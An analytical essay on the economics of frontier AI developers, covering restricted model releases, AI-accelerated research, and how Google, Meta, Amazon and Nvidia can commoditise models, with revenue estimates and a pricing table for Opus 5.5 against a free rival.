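A developer can limit sales of its best model to customers it chooses. This makes it harder for competitors to buy the model's answers and train on them. The developer can also charge a high price to customers for whom failures are expensive, without offering everyone else the same terms.

A developer that releases a model only to selected customers gives up the revenue from everyone else. Suppose a general release would earn $1.5 billion in its first month, in a market of constant size. If its revenue then fell at the typical rate of 96% a year, it would earn about $6.4 billion in total. If a restricted release slowed the decline to 80% a year because rivals could not distil the model, it would earn about eight times its first month's revenue in total. To match the general release, the selected customers would have to pay about $0.8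 billion in the first month, more than half of what the whole market would have paid.

OpenAI gave a few companies, including Stripe and Duolingo, early access to GPT-4 before announcing it in March 2023. By July it had opened the model to all paying API customers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it would lose a lot by delaying their general release. Screening customers also costs it revenue. Lorica reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms.

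### Using AI to speed up research

The price of a frontier model depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals, and a developer that improves faster can stay further ahead. Suppose the best model's score on a test rises by two points a month and open-weight models are three months behind, a gap of six points. If AI tools double the leader's pace and its rivals are still three months behind, the gap grows to 12 points and the leader can charge more. If the rivals use the same tools and cut their lag to six weeks, the gap stays at six points.

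Mowshowitz considers "closing the loop", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, the core of Anthropic's business plan. There is evidence that models already help. GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut its serving costs, and OpenAI reports that Codex agents account for 99.8% of the output tokens its staff use each week. The 99.8% figure shows how much the staff rely on agents, but not how much faster their research has become.

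For this plan to work, open-weight models would have to fall further behind, and they have not clearly done so. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their coding agents to the public, including to companies that train competing models. Safety measures can slow the plan too. EconoTimes reported on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier pretraining run, the first stage of training, until at least January 2027. Its researchers must also wait 14 days before they use a newly trained frontier model in their work. That is about 15% of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured on 3 December, and a rival that does not wait could gain those 14 days with every model.

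### Companies that can give models away

Google, Meta and Amazon earn most of their money from other products, and a cheap model can increase sales of those products. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002, explaining that a company benefits when products used alongside its own become cheaper. Google gives away its Gemma models, and it can use Gemini to keep people searching and to sell cloud services. Amazon rents out computers, so a free model that runs on them can bring it customers. Nvidia has a similar interest, because cheap models increase demand for chips. According to secwatch.observer, it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models.

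Meta published its Llama models for anyone to download, and Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not the company's business. Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $112 billion in 2024. That would pay for more than two years of losses at OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, when its adjusted loss was equivalent to about $44 billion a year.

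Once a company has trained a model, letting people download it costs the company almost nothing, because users pay for the chips that run it. A free chat service costs more, because it uses the company's own chips, which the company could rent to someone else while computing is scarce.

A free model hurts a company such as Anthropic more when it is nearly as good as the company's own. On Amazon's software tasks, the most Anthropic could charge for an Opus 5.5 run was $1.41 plus a fifth of what a failure costs the customer. The table applies this formula to a customer who loses $200 on each failure.

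| Change to Ergo | Highest price for an Opus run |
|---|---|
| None | $41.41 |
| Amazon pays for the computing, so Ergo is free to run | $40.00 |
| Ergo closes half the gap in failures | $21.41 |
| Ergo closes the whole gap | $1.41 |

Spending by Google, Meta or Amazon on research therefore threatens a company that sells only models much more than their spending on free tokens. But for a customer who can cheaply correct failures, the two matter about equally. If a failure costs $10, the highest price for an Opus run is $3.41. A free Ergo would lower it to $2.00, and closing the whole gap would lower it to $1.41.

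Amazon and Google have a reason not to push Anthropic too hard. Their shares in the company were worth about $308 billion at the November price, so a 10% fall in its value would cost them about $31 billion on paper. Pushing too hard would also put at risk at least $231 billion of computing that Anthropic has promised to buy from them. OpenAI has no such protection from Google, and its free users can switch to Gemini for free.
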